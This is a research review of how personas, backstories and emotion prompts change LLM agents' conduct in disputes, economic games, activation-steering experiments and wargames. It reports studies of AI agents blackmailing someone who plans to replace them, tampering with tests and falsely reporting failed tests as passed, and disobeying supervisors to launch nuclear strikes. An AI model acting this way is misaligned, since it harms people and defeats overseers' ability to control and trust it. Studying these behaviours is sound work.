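The researchers measured conduct by sorting what each side wrote using a scheme from negotiation research. The scheme separates appeals to interests (what somebody needs), rights (rules and fairness) and power (threats and accusations). Appeals to rights and power count as competitive, while appeals to interests count as cooperative, along with proposals, concessions and hopeful remarks about a shared goal. Facts and remarks about procedure are neutral.

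Here is how the scheme applies to an invented dispute about a bicycle.

| Move | Category | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer points out that the listing showed a blue bicycle and a red one came. | Facts (neutral) | Nothing, since it opens the exchange |
| 2. The seller replies that shop policy rules out refunds. | Rights (competitive) | Escalation |
| 3. The buyer threatens to warn the whole cycling club about the seller. | Power (competitive) | Competitive reciprocation |
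| 4. The seller offers half the money back. | Proposal (cooperative) | De-escalation |
| 5. The buyer explains that the bicycle has to match a team's colours. | Interests (cooperative) | Cooperative reciprocation |
| 6. The seller agrees to swap it for a blue one. | Concession (cooperative) | Cooperative reciprocation |

The escalation ratio is the share of the other side's non-competitive moves that a speaker answers competitively. The buyer made two non-competitive moves, the first and the fifth, and the seller answered one of them competitively, by citing shop policy, so the seller's ratio is 50%. The buyer's ratio is zero.

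This result is odd because most readers would say the buyer escalated by making a threat. But the ratio counts only who turns competitive first, and quoting a refund policy always counts as competitive. A threat in reply to a policy is therefore reciprocation, however much it raises the stakes. This can skew the results toward counting the seller as the one who escalated, since both sides' instructions mention that all sales are final but only the seller has a reason to invoke the rule.

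The scheme also misses some of what makes a quarrel personal. "You are a liar" counts as power, the same category as threats that contain no insult. "I sent exactly what I advertised" would normally count as a fact, although it may be pure self-justification.

In the 2026 study, GPT-4o did the sorting and was about 81% accurate on a test set of 25 human disputes. Three people first tried to label those disputes themselves but disagreed too much, so they marked the model's labels right or wrong instead. That is an easier task, and it probably inflates the accuracy figure a little.

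### The angriest model never walked away

The 2025 study also measured anger, using a small language model trained to recognise emotion to score each message from 0 to 1. The researchers compared the overall level of these scores and how they changed over a dispute. The table gives the overall level, calculated from the human average and each model's reported distance from it.

| Who argued | Average rounds | Disputes ending in a walk-away | Overall anger |
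|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 0.65 |

All four models sounded angrier than people. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern over time, though human disputes varied more from one to the next. Claude sounded by far the angriest but never walked away. Gemini sounded only slightly angrier than GPT-4.1 but walked away from more than half of its disputes. The tone of a model's messages was therefore a poor predictor of how its disputes ended.

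The anger scores may be unreliable, though. In a Claude dispute that Kwon and colleagues print, the buyer acknowledges that both sides feel hurt and offers to withdraw its review in return for an apology for "those terrible names". The classifier scored this at 0.83 for anger. It seems to respond to the mention of insults, even in an attempt to make peace, and Claude's agents mentioned the insults often.

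These figures describe whole models. The study assigned the agents personalities to make the comparison with people fair, and it did not test agents without them, so the personality adjectives could account for all of the extra anger or none of it.

### Did disagreeable or neurotic agents escalate more?

The 2026 study comes closer to an answer by using regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while holding the others steady. The factors were the agent's five traits, its opponent's five traits and whether the agent was the buyer or the seller.

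The coefficients below come from the escalation results table in the supplement. Each is the change in the escalation ratio, in percentage points, for one step up in the trait, so a negative number for agreeableness means that less agreeable agents escalated more. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the trait made no difference.

| Who argued | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Did low agreeableness raise escalation? | Did high neuroticism? |
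|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2.45 (p < 0.001) | 1.02 (p = 0.024) | Yes | Probably, slightly |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.37 (p = 0.004) | 0.70 (p = 0.159) | Yes | Not clearly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.92 (p = 0.125) | −0.27 (p = 0.684) | No | No |
| People | −0.73 (p = 0.624) | 1.01 (p = 0.436) | Not clearly | Not clearly |

If each of the six agreeableness levels counts as one step, the least agreeable Claude agent's escalation ratio is about 12 percentage points higher than the most agreeable one's, and the difference for GPT-4o mini is about 7 points. These are noticeable effects for three adjectives, but whether an agent was the buyer or the seller mattered at least as much. Claude sellers escalated about 14 points more than Claude buyers, and the gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, 7 for Gemini and 17 for people. Some of this gap probably comes from sellers quoting the no-refunds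 rule.

The use of power moves supports the agreeableness result and avoids the problem with quoted policies. Each step down in agreeableness raised the share of threats and accusations by 1.75 points in Claude and 1.36 in GPT-4o mini (both p < 0.001). Each step up in neuroticism raised it by 0.93 points in Claude and 0.65 in GPT-4o mini. Neither trait had a detectable effect on Gemini's threats and accusations.

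Each step down in agreeableness also made GPT-4o mini agents 1.83 points worse at calming things down. (The paper's main text gives this number a minus sign, which would reverse its meaning, but both tables show it as positive.) Gemini's neurotic agents, by contrast, didn't escalate more, but they were more likely to be the one who walked away. Each step up in neuroticism cut the odds of staying by about a sixth.

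The researchers made an apology more important to the more agreeable agents, to copy a pattern in the human data. A disagreeable agent therefore had different goals as well as different adjectives, and the regression can't separate their effects. The difference in goals seems unlikely to have produced more threats by itself, but it could have contributed.

### Whether the models behaved like people

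Kwon and colleagues mainly tested whether models with assigned traits can stand in for people with those traits, and concluded that they can't. In their reading, neuroticism had the strongest influence on how people's disputes ended, while extraversion and agreeableness mattered more in the models. For example, neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but no model showed this. Agreeable agents got worse deals in all three models, but agreeable people didn't.

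The paper's advice not to treat these agents as substitutes for people is sensible, but its evidence that the models are unlike people is weaker than it looks because the human results are so noisy. The paper counts a model as matching people on escalation if both have significant personality effects or both lack them, so Gemini matches and Claude doesn't. But Claude's coefficient for neuroticism is 1.02 and the human one is 1.01, and Claude's is significant only because its uncertainty is smaller. For agreeableness, the human p-value implies a true coefficient anywhere between about −3.7 and +2.2, which includes the estimates for all three models.

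Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. The main table of conduct results includes 60 trait tests for each group, and about three of those would be significant even if there were no real effects. The human group had five significant results. Claude's agreeableness effect on escalation is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but its neuroticism effect isn't.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent about Claude. The main table lists no personality effect on how often Claude returned a competitive move, but the full results in the supplement list three. Claude agents returned competitive moves more often when they were less agreeable (3.39 points per step) or more neurotic (2.96), and less often when their opponent was more neurotic (2.78). If the supplement is right, personality influenced Claude more consistently than the paper suggests.

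The evidence for differences between models is stronger. Claude and Gemini got the same kinds of adjectives and the same jersey, but the gap between them on agreeableness is too large to put down to chance. An operator who tests a grumpy persona on one model can't assume it will behave the same way on another. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) want to use adjustable personas to study negotiation, and in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* they list such differences between models among the limits of their method. They also warn that equal steps in a prompt may not produce equal steps in behaviour, which applies to "a bit" and "very" as well.

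### Stronger doses

The effects may have been inconsistent because the persona was weak, or because the dispute was already so heated that a personality had little to add. The agents' rules probably weakened the effects too, since the 2026 prompt required them to offer at least one compromise whenever they rejected an offer. A "very uncooperative" agent therefore had two contradictory instructions, and the one about compromise was more specific.

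Two newer experiments are relevant, though neither is an exact repeat. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) reused the jersey dispute but gave the buyer only one trait, set high or low, and the seller no personality. The disagreeable buyer was "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile". For most of the dispute, the disagreeable and neurotic buyers gave up less than 10% of their refund demands, while the agreeable buyer eventually conceded more than 40%. Agreeable buyers reached a deal in 20% of disputes and disagreeable buyers in none.

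Every agreement rate in the experiment is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten disputes per condition, so the difference between 20% and zero may reflect only two conversations. Refusing to concede also isn't the same as escalating. But a single trait, unmixed with others, does seem to have changed what agents did. An AI judge was worse at telling the traits apart in the dispute than in small talk or a cooperative task, which supports the idea that the dispute leaves less room for personality.

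In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) included a comparison that both KODIS studies lack, agents with no personality. They described their disagreeable agents with seven adjectives, each preceded by "very": unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. When agents haggled over the price of a product, with 100 runs per condition, GPT-4o's rate of agreement fell from 37% with no personality to 1% with disagreeable agents, and DeepSeek V3.1's fell from 18% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4's also fell to zero, but the paper reports its rate with no personality as 40% in one place and 31% in another.

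"Uncooperative" comes close to an order not to agree, so the disagreeable agents might just have been obeying it. To check, the researchers told other agents never to accept an offer. Those agents behaved differently from the disagreeable ones, which hardly ever accepted an offer but kept making counteroffers at nearly the normal rate. When the researchers replaced the nasty adjectives with neutral paraphrases, the effect shrank, and how much remained depended on the model. Some of the damage therefore came from the harshness of the words rather than the trait they describe.

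These results suggest that adjectives can make an agent harder to deal with if there are enough of them and nothing dilutes them. Three such adjectives among fifteen had a modest effect on two of the three models. The results don't show that an agent would hold a grudge, since the simulated disputes were limited to 25 rounds and nothing carried over from one to the next. The models in the two KODIS studies are also old. All of them came out in 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the models that operators use in late 2026. The newest study to use the scenario, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), has people argue and a model mediate.

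Keluskar and colleagues' most relevant test for coding agents like Rathbun had teams of three agents write software together. With the hostile adjectives, disagreement rose from 2% or less of the agents' conversational moves to about half in Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3. Only Grok-3 completed significantly less of the work. GPT-4o and DeepSeek completed 13% and 18% less, but with only five tasks, those differences could be noise. An operator who judged such a team only by its code might therefore not notice that the agents had become hostile. In this test the hostility reached only other agents, whereas Rathbun could argue with a maintainer and do so on a blog.

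## Backstories and emotions in games of trust and punishment

In the refund disputes, researchers had to judge from the wording whether an agent had turned hostile, and even quoting a shop policy counted as escalation. Hostility is easier to count in games where agents must give up points to punish another player. If punishment requires giving up four points, for example, researchers can see how often an agent chooses it and whether requiring more points deters it.

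When people call an agent angry, they may mean that it writes angry things, that it does what angry people do, or that something inside the model works like anger and causes its behavior. One of these can be true without the others. A transcript shows what the agent wrote, and the payoffs show what it did. To learn whether an internal state caused the behavior, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the behavior changes too.

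### Paying to punish a stranger

In a third-party punishment game, an observer watches one player divide points with another and can spend their own points to punish the divider. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran this game with people and language models in *Outraged AI*. In their version, two players have earned 30 points together. The first proposes a split that the second must accept. The observer has 10 points.

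Suppose the first player keeps 18 points and gives the second player 12, and the observer must give up 4 points to punish the first player. If the observer accepts the split, the three players finish with 18, 12 and 10. If the observer punishes, they finish with 0, 12 and 6. The second player gains nothing from the punishment, and the observer never meets either of them again, so an observer who cared only about points would never give up points to punish. Over 60 rounds, the split ranged from 15:15 to 20:10, and the number of points required to punish ranged from 0 to 9.

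The 4,068 agents ran on four models, GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,017 agents per model. Each agent received the profile of one of the 1,017 Chinese adults who had played the same game. The profile gave the person's age, gender and scores on five questionnaires, which covered sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, concern for other people's payoffs, depression and autistic traits. It included no personal history or grievance.

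After seeing each split, and again after deciding, the agent reported its emotion as two numbers from −100 to +100, one for how pleasant it was and one for how intense. All four models punished more often than people did. Punishment jumped as soon as a split was slightly unequal, at 16:14, and stayed high. The cost of punishing deterred the models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

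Agents that reported worse feelings about an unfair split also punished more. With cost held constant, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. A smaller experiment in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) also linked punishment to negative, intense emotion, though Qwen-2.5 reported emotions closer to neutral than other models did.

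This correlation doesn't show that the emotion caused the punishment. An unfair split might lead a model both to give a low emotion rating and to punish, without one causing the other. Liu and colleagues therefore reran the game without the emotion questions, and punishment fell. Their coefficients imply that asking about emotion roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and for o3-mini, and multiplied them by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 11 for DeepSeek-V3.

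They conclude that an emotional state inside the model helps to drive the decision. A simpler explanation is that the agent's report becomes part of the text it continues from. A model that has scored its feelings at −70 is writing for a character who has declared their outrage, and in human writing such characters usually act on it. Being asked about feelings may also imply that they should matter. As a control, some of the human participants solved sums on the same grid instead of reporting emotions, and this didn't make them punish more. The main text reports no results from such a control for the models.

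The question made the agents harsher even though it named no particular feeling, unlike Ani's prompt, which named one and told her to act on it. Operators might get the same effect from an instruction such as "reflect on how this refusal makes you feel before you reply."

The effect of the profiles is much less clear. Liu and colleagues also ran 1,017 agents per model without profiles and found that agents with profiles were more like people in how their emotions related to their choices. The main text doesn't report punishment rates for this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether profiles made agents more or less punitive.

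The observers in this game had also suffered no harm themselves, whereas Rathbun was the one whose code the maintainer had rejected. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests something closer to retaliation. In its game, players contribute tokens to a common fund and can pay to fine one another. The correlation between the fines an agent received in one round and the fines it imposed in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every model size, so the agents hardly retaliated. An agent that is strict about fairness between strangers may not react strongly to how it is treated itself.

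### Twenty short backstories

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, tested backstories they wrote for 20 Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a few sentences of background. Hugo Campos, for example, is a security guard at a Lisbon bar who had a hard upbringing and retaliates without hesitation if he feels betrayed. Mariana Santos is a law student who lost the credit for a group project to a colleague, and Francisco Moreira is a retired fisherman who always shared his catch. The researchers prompted each agent to be its assigned character and to "Decide based on who you are, not what seems fair."

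In each round, the agent and its partner each say something and then secretly choose to split or steal.

| | Partner splits | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent splits** | 3 points each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent steals** | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

Suppose Hugo splits in the first of the 15 rounds and the partner steals, leaving Hugo with nothing. In the second round, stealing earns Hugo more whatever the partner does. Hugo gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner splits, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner steals. A single theft could therefore be motivated by greed as easily as by revenge. A lasting grudge, however, can lower Hugo's total. Hugo finishes with 42 points if both players split in the remaining 14 rounds, but with 14 if both keep stealing.

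To identify retaliation, Leon and colleagues calculated how often an agent stole immediately after its partner had stolen. They also sorted each game into a named strategy, such as "grim trigger", where a player cooperates until the other steals and then never cooperates again. That label needs some caution because the rule, as written, would also apply it to an agent that split at first and later stole unprovoked, if its partner stole in the final round.

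Each of the 20 characters played only one game for each combination of four models and two temperature settings (which control how random the wording is). That made eight games per character and 160 games in total, with 2,400 rounds. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, whose instructions covered how to talk but not when to steal.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the characters into five personality groups, then compared the groups. Two "analytical" characters had the lowest rate of mutual splitting: Rita, an emotionally detached philosophy student, and André, an economics student who loves risk. These two and the self-interested group, which includes a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, stole most often from a partner who was splitting. The kind and dutiful characters did so least often. The emotionally vulnerable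 group, which includes Mariana and Hugo, mostly cooperated.

The characters' dispositions roughly predicted who stole. It is harder to tell whether their pasts did, because the backstories mix events with attitudes. Rui, a mechanic, lost out to cheats in business and now distrusts smooth talkers. Lúcia, a grocer, had customers who never paid and still gives credit to anyone who needs it. Both have been cheated, but Rui is in the self-interested group and Lúcia in the prosocial one. If the groups' results hold for these two, their behavior depended on the lesson each drew from the loss. An operator who writes only "a colleague once stole your work" doesn't specify that lesson, so the model has to supply it.

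The game was also a poor test of revenge, because the rarest outcome was the partner stealing from an agent that had split. Hugo's instruction to retaliate can't have applied often. Leon and colleagues suggest giving the partner a fixed policy in future, which would help a lot.

The models and the study design also limit the findings. Phi-4 and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 almost always split, whoever they were playing, so most of the variation came from two Gemma models. All four are small models that run on a local computer, and they played only in European Portuguese. The Ministral agents often gave away their decision at the end of their speech. The analytical group played only 16 games, and the paper reports no significance tests for differences between groups. There was no run without a persona, so even the thieves may have stolen no more than the same model would by default.

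The agents' topics of conversation give some idea of why they stole. Agents tended to talk about vengeance in rounds where both players stole, while an agent that stole from a splitting partner was more likely to talk about money or practical circumstances. Much of the one-sided stealing therefore looks calculating rather than spiteful. Even then the tone was mostly neutral, so an agent's expressed mood is a poor guide to its next move. The topic labels are rough, though, because the model that assigned them had to divide 100 points among five topics with no option for "other".

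*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) included a run without a persona in a game about risk. Llama-3.3-70B chose among nine spots, where the farther ones held more reward but a greater chance of capture by a predator. On average it chose spot 4.3 without a persona, 3.1 with a cautious persona and 7.2 with a bold one. The predator caught the bold agents in 58% of rounds instead of 24%. These personas included an attitude to risk and an intention to act on it, but no life story, so a few lines can change behavior a great deal when they directly address the decision at hand.

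When the agents played in pairs, they also divided up the credit or blame after each round. Like people, they claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the gap was less than half as large as in people. People with more of this bias tended to give less weight to their partner's interests. In the agents, that link disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for how far apart the partners' choices had been, so how an agent assigned credit and blame did little to predict how it would treat its partner.

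### Telling an agent to be angry

Assigning a model an emotion is an older method. In 2024 Mozikov and colleagues studied models' emotional decisions in cooperation and bargaining games. Liu and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which prompts such as "you are angry" changed what models did. They object that an imposed emotion can't show whether a model has emotion-like states of its own, so their 2025 study asked models to report their states instead. For someone writing a persona file, though, the imposed emotion is what needs testing.

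The largest recent test is *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026). A buyer agent and a seller agent haggled over 350 real products, and each agent had one of five emotions or none. The neutral agents received no text about emotion. These are the averages across five models for four of the buyer's six conditions.

| Buyer's emotion | Deals | Rejections | No result before the turns ran out | Average turns |
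|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 6.1 |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 13.9 |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 13.6 |

The deal rates look low partly because half of the negotiations were designed so that no deal was possible. If an item cost the seller $50 and retailed at $100, the buyer could spend either $120 or $40, and a buyer with $40 was right to walk away because that was less than the seller's cost. But the angry buyers also walked away from nearly all the deals they could have made, even though sellers cut their prices about twice as fast for them as for neutral buyers.

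Each emotion came with a line of advice. For anger it was "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value", which sounds like advice for a seller and hardly explains why a buyer would leave. Luca and colleagues also tested the emotion word without the advice. Deal rates barely changed, averaging 0.4% for angry buyers, 15.2% for neutral ones and 28.9% for happy ones, so the word itself apparently accounted for most of the effect.

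All five models showed the same pattern, which is some of the firmest evidence that an emotion instruction changes what an agent does as well as how it sounds. The instruction changed the agents' willingness to reach a deal, but Luca and colleagues didn't count threats or insults, and leaving a shop is a mild form of conflict. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also old by late 2026.

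### Changing the state inside the model

None of these experiments shows what inside the model caused its behavior. Researchers use activation steering to investigate that. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers record this activity while the model processes stories about, for example, desperate characters, and again while it processes other stories. They average each set of recordings and subtract the second average from the first. They can then add the resulting direction to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model works on a different task. The prompt stays the same, so any change in behavior comes from the intervention.

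*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that in 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found representations of many emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that steering them changed how often the model misbehaved. The representations of the current speaker's emotion overlapped with those from third-person stories. This suggests that Claude represents its own side of a conversation partly as it would represent somebody in a novel, which fits the account of models as players of characters.

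*Gemotions*, an informal replication in Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, reports rates of coercion in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which an agent learns a compromising secret about someone who plans to replace it.

| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract calm | 91% |
| Add desperation | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Add calm | 82% |

All the changes go in the expected direction, but they are small. If each rate came from, say, 100 runs, chance could easily produce the gaps of three to five points from the unsteered model, and even the nine-point gap between adding and subtracting calm would be of borderline statistical significance. The scenario mattered more than the steering, since the model blackmailed in most runs even without steering.

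The effects on cheating are much larger. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday tasks, none of which involved cheating. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering with them. The model cheated 97% of the time normally and 39% when they subtracted a moderate amount of the direction. On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. At these moderate strengths, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it gave up on honest fixes later when the direction was subtracted and sooner when it was added.

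A bigger subtraction stopped the cheating entirely, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model kept reporting that failed tests had passed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also found that subtracting desperation reduced cheating less than subtracting "going badly" did. Feeling may still have played a part, because when they split the "going badly" direction, subtracting the half that captured mood reduced cheating the most. If something similar drives escalation, a run of rejections could push an agent towards drastic action even without an emotional persona. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a survey of such research, lists a study by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders in which repeated rejection alone made models perform worse, though nobody has shown that it makes them vindictive.

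Pushing a model's activity in a meaningless direction can change its behaviour, so the survey's conclusion that behaviour changes whenever researchers edit representations of this kind is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked this in seven games in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*. When Llama-3.2-3B reasoned step by step, emotion directions moved its choices by an average of 28% of the possible range, and random directions by 29%.

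The emotion directions were slightly better than random directions at moving choices the way emotions move people's. For the same model, this human-like shift was about 7% of the range, compared with 0.4% for random directions. It was clearest in some models playing the ultimatum game, where a player who receives a stingy offer can retaliate by rejecting it, but then gets nothing. In what Lin and colleagues call the escalation game, an auction where players keep bidding to avoid losing what they have already put in, several models showed no such shift or moved slightly the other way.

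Finding an "anger" direction in a model also shows less than it may seem to. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that simple averages of word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other, can also identify the emotion in stories that never name it. Models that represent emotions similarly can still behave differently. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 arranged emotions in nearly the same way, but Qwen scored 0.80 and Llama 0.20 on a scale of how readily a model yields on what it believes. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to Anthropic's term "functional emotions", arguing that a real emotion would involve interpreting a situation and reorganising processing across many systems.

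Asking an agent about its internal state may not reveal how it will act, even if that state affects its conduct. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests and their behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but self-descriptions only weakly. Combining the two kinds could make a model describe itself as cautious while it gambled more. The study covered risk, not anger, but if anger works the same way, an agent that calmly accepts a rejection could still be about to retaliate.

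## Wargames: personality labels against stated objectives

In a wargame, players take the roles of governments or commanders in a fictional crisis and choose moves that can range from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike. Researchers who run wargames with language models have to tell each model whom it is playing. Some describe a temperament, such as "aggressive", and others state the player's objectives. Persona files often mix the two, but a few wargame studies changed one without the other.

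### Pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a personality label can have no effect. It compared language models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played senior officials advising the US president in a crisis set in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the group's commander wants permission to use a new defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself.

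In the first move, each team picks rules for opening fire. By the second, the system has killed Chinese fishermen, and the team picks a response, which can include diplomacy, cyberattacks and an invasion. The game has 21 possible actions in all, and the researchers designed it to have no best answer.

For the simulated teams, a single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote their whole conversation and then chose the team's actions. The conversation was about 1,050 words long per move. Each setup had 80 games, with ten teams playing eight versions of the crisis.

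In one test, the prompt described a team's members as all "strict pacifists" or all "aggressive sociopaths". The teams' choices did not differ significantly in either move, with any of the three models. Changing the mix of ages, genders and professions also made no significant difference.

This is surprising, because the options included both firing at Chinese vessels and holding fire at all costs. One possible reason is that the simulated players in the transcripts made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". This persisted even when the prompt stressed that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. If a model writes the same polite discussion whoever the players are, they will probably reach the same decision.

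The prompt may also have weakened the effect of the personality labels. It gave the players offices such as Deputy Secretary of Defense and asked the model to imitate humans as accurately as possible. Few people in that job are strict pacifists, so the model may have imitated a typical official instead of following the label. In the refund disputes, where each agent played one person, less agreeable agents did escalate somewhat more in two of the three models.

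The test could also have missed small effects. The margins of error for comparisons between setups were mostly plus or minus 7 to 15 percentage points, so a label that raised the use of some action from 40% to 45% of games wouldn't have shown up. The test only rules out the large difference one would expect from the labels.

The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old by late 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o already produced better discussions than GPT-3.5, and Lamparth and colleagues expected further improvement. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pacifist test with current models.

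In the nearest later work, *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) gave GPT-4o and three open models 50 different personas in a conquest game similar to Risk. The model set priorities at the start, such as how readily to attack a stronger neighbour, and software then chose each move based on those priorities.

When the models set priorities directly from their personas, the priorities hardly varied. They varied much more when a model first answered a questionnaire in character and the researchers converted its answers into priorities. With this extra step, players whose personas suggested strategic thinking did better. Every player had the same mission, to occupy the whole board, so a persona made much difference only after the questionnaire step had turned it into specific priorities.

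### The president's three priorities

Lamparth and colleagues also tested stated objectives in the same game, running the simulations with and without a list of the president's priorities in the briefing. The priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, minimise damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

Unlike the personality labels, the list changed what the models did in the first move. With the list, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 chose each of two hold-fire rules 24 points less often, and GPT-4o chose one of them 10 points less often. The list had no significant effect on the second move.

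All three models became less committed to holding fire, which an operator probably wouldn't have predicted, since one of the three priorities was to avoid escalation. Perhaps the models gave more weight to the first priority, protecting the crew, and took it to mean being ready to shoot. So a stated objective can change an agent's behavior when an extreme personality doesn't, but not necessarily in the way the operator intended.

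### Nations with histories and goals

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave their agents histories and goals. The agents represented eight nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries, that interacted for 14 simulated days. The same model ran all eight agents in each simulation. Each day, an agent could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 27.

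The descriptions combined history with aims. Orange wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". Yellow, a former colony of White, believed in peaceful coexistence.

The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation that took one de-escalatory action and one violent action in a day would score 26. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks, and its agents occasionally launched nuclear weapons. GPT-4's agents never used violence in that scenario.

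An appendix reports reruns of the peaceful scenario with parts of the prompt removed. One version removed the nations' histories with each other but kept their goals, and another did the reverse, which comes close to testing backstory and goals separately. Each version had ten runs per model.

Neither change significantly affected the average escalation score. Severe actions, meaning violent or nuclear ones, were a different matter.

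| Model | Severe actions with the full prompt | Without histories | Without goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2% of actions | No clear change | Significant fall |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | No significant change | No significant change |
| GPT-4 | 0% | No significant change | No significant change |

GPT-4 and Claude took almost no severe actions to begin with, so their results show little about whether goals cause violence. Of the three models, only GPT-3.5 attacked often enough for a decrease to be visible.

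The average score was also a poor way to detect the effect of removing the goals. A typical GPT-3.5 run had about 11 violent actions and one nuclear attack. Spread over eight nations and 14 days, these add about 3.5 points to an average of 20.9, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Removing the goals could therefore have stopped every attack and lowered the average by only slightly more than its margin of error.

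Still, this is weak evidence that a nation's goals matter more than its history. It comes from one obsolete model, and testing seven prompt changes on three models makes 21 comparisons, about one of which would look significant by chance. The behaviour of individual nations gives the claim some support. Orange and Red, which both wanted more territory, were among the nations most prone to severe actions, while Yellow and Green were rarely as violent. The nations hardly differed in their milder actions.

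*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, showed violence similar to that of the 2023 models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

### Two leaders with life stories

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games.

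Payne gave the leaders elaborate personas, modelled loosely on the early Cold War.

| | President Alpha | Premier Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Past | Harvard-educated; early failures in foreign policy | Rose from humble origins through cunning |
| Temperament | Cautious, intellectual, image-conscious, deliberative, firm | Unpredictable, cunning, dramatic, pragmatic, ambitious |
| Tolerance for risk | Moderate | High |
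| Main concerns | Credibility, avoiding war, holding alliances together | Prestige, ideology, personal legacy |

The models used this material when explaining their moves. Gemini wrote, "As Premier Beta, my reputation is built on challenging the established order", which closely follows the leader's biography. Claude, also playing Beta, warned that losing would end its "personal legacy". But stated reasons aren't always the real causes, and the models cited other parts of the prompt just as readily, as when Claude wrote in one game, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now."

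Payne assigned the role of aggressor separately from the personas and gave it to Alpha's side in every game, although Alpha was the cautious one who wanted to avoid war. The scenarios also made restraint riskier. In one, allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

The rules also favored escalation. On each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory. A lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the rules gave no reward for keeping the peace.

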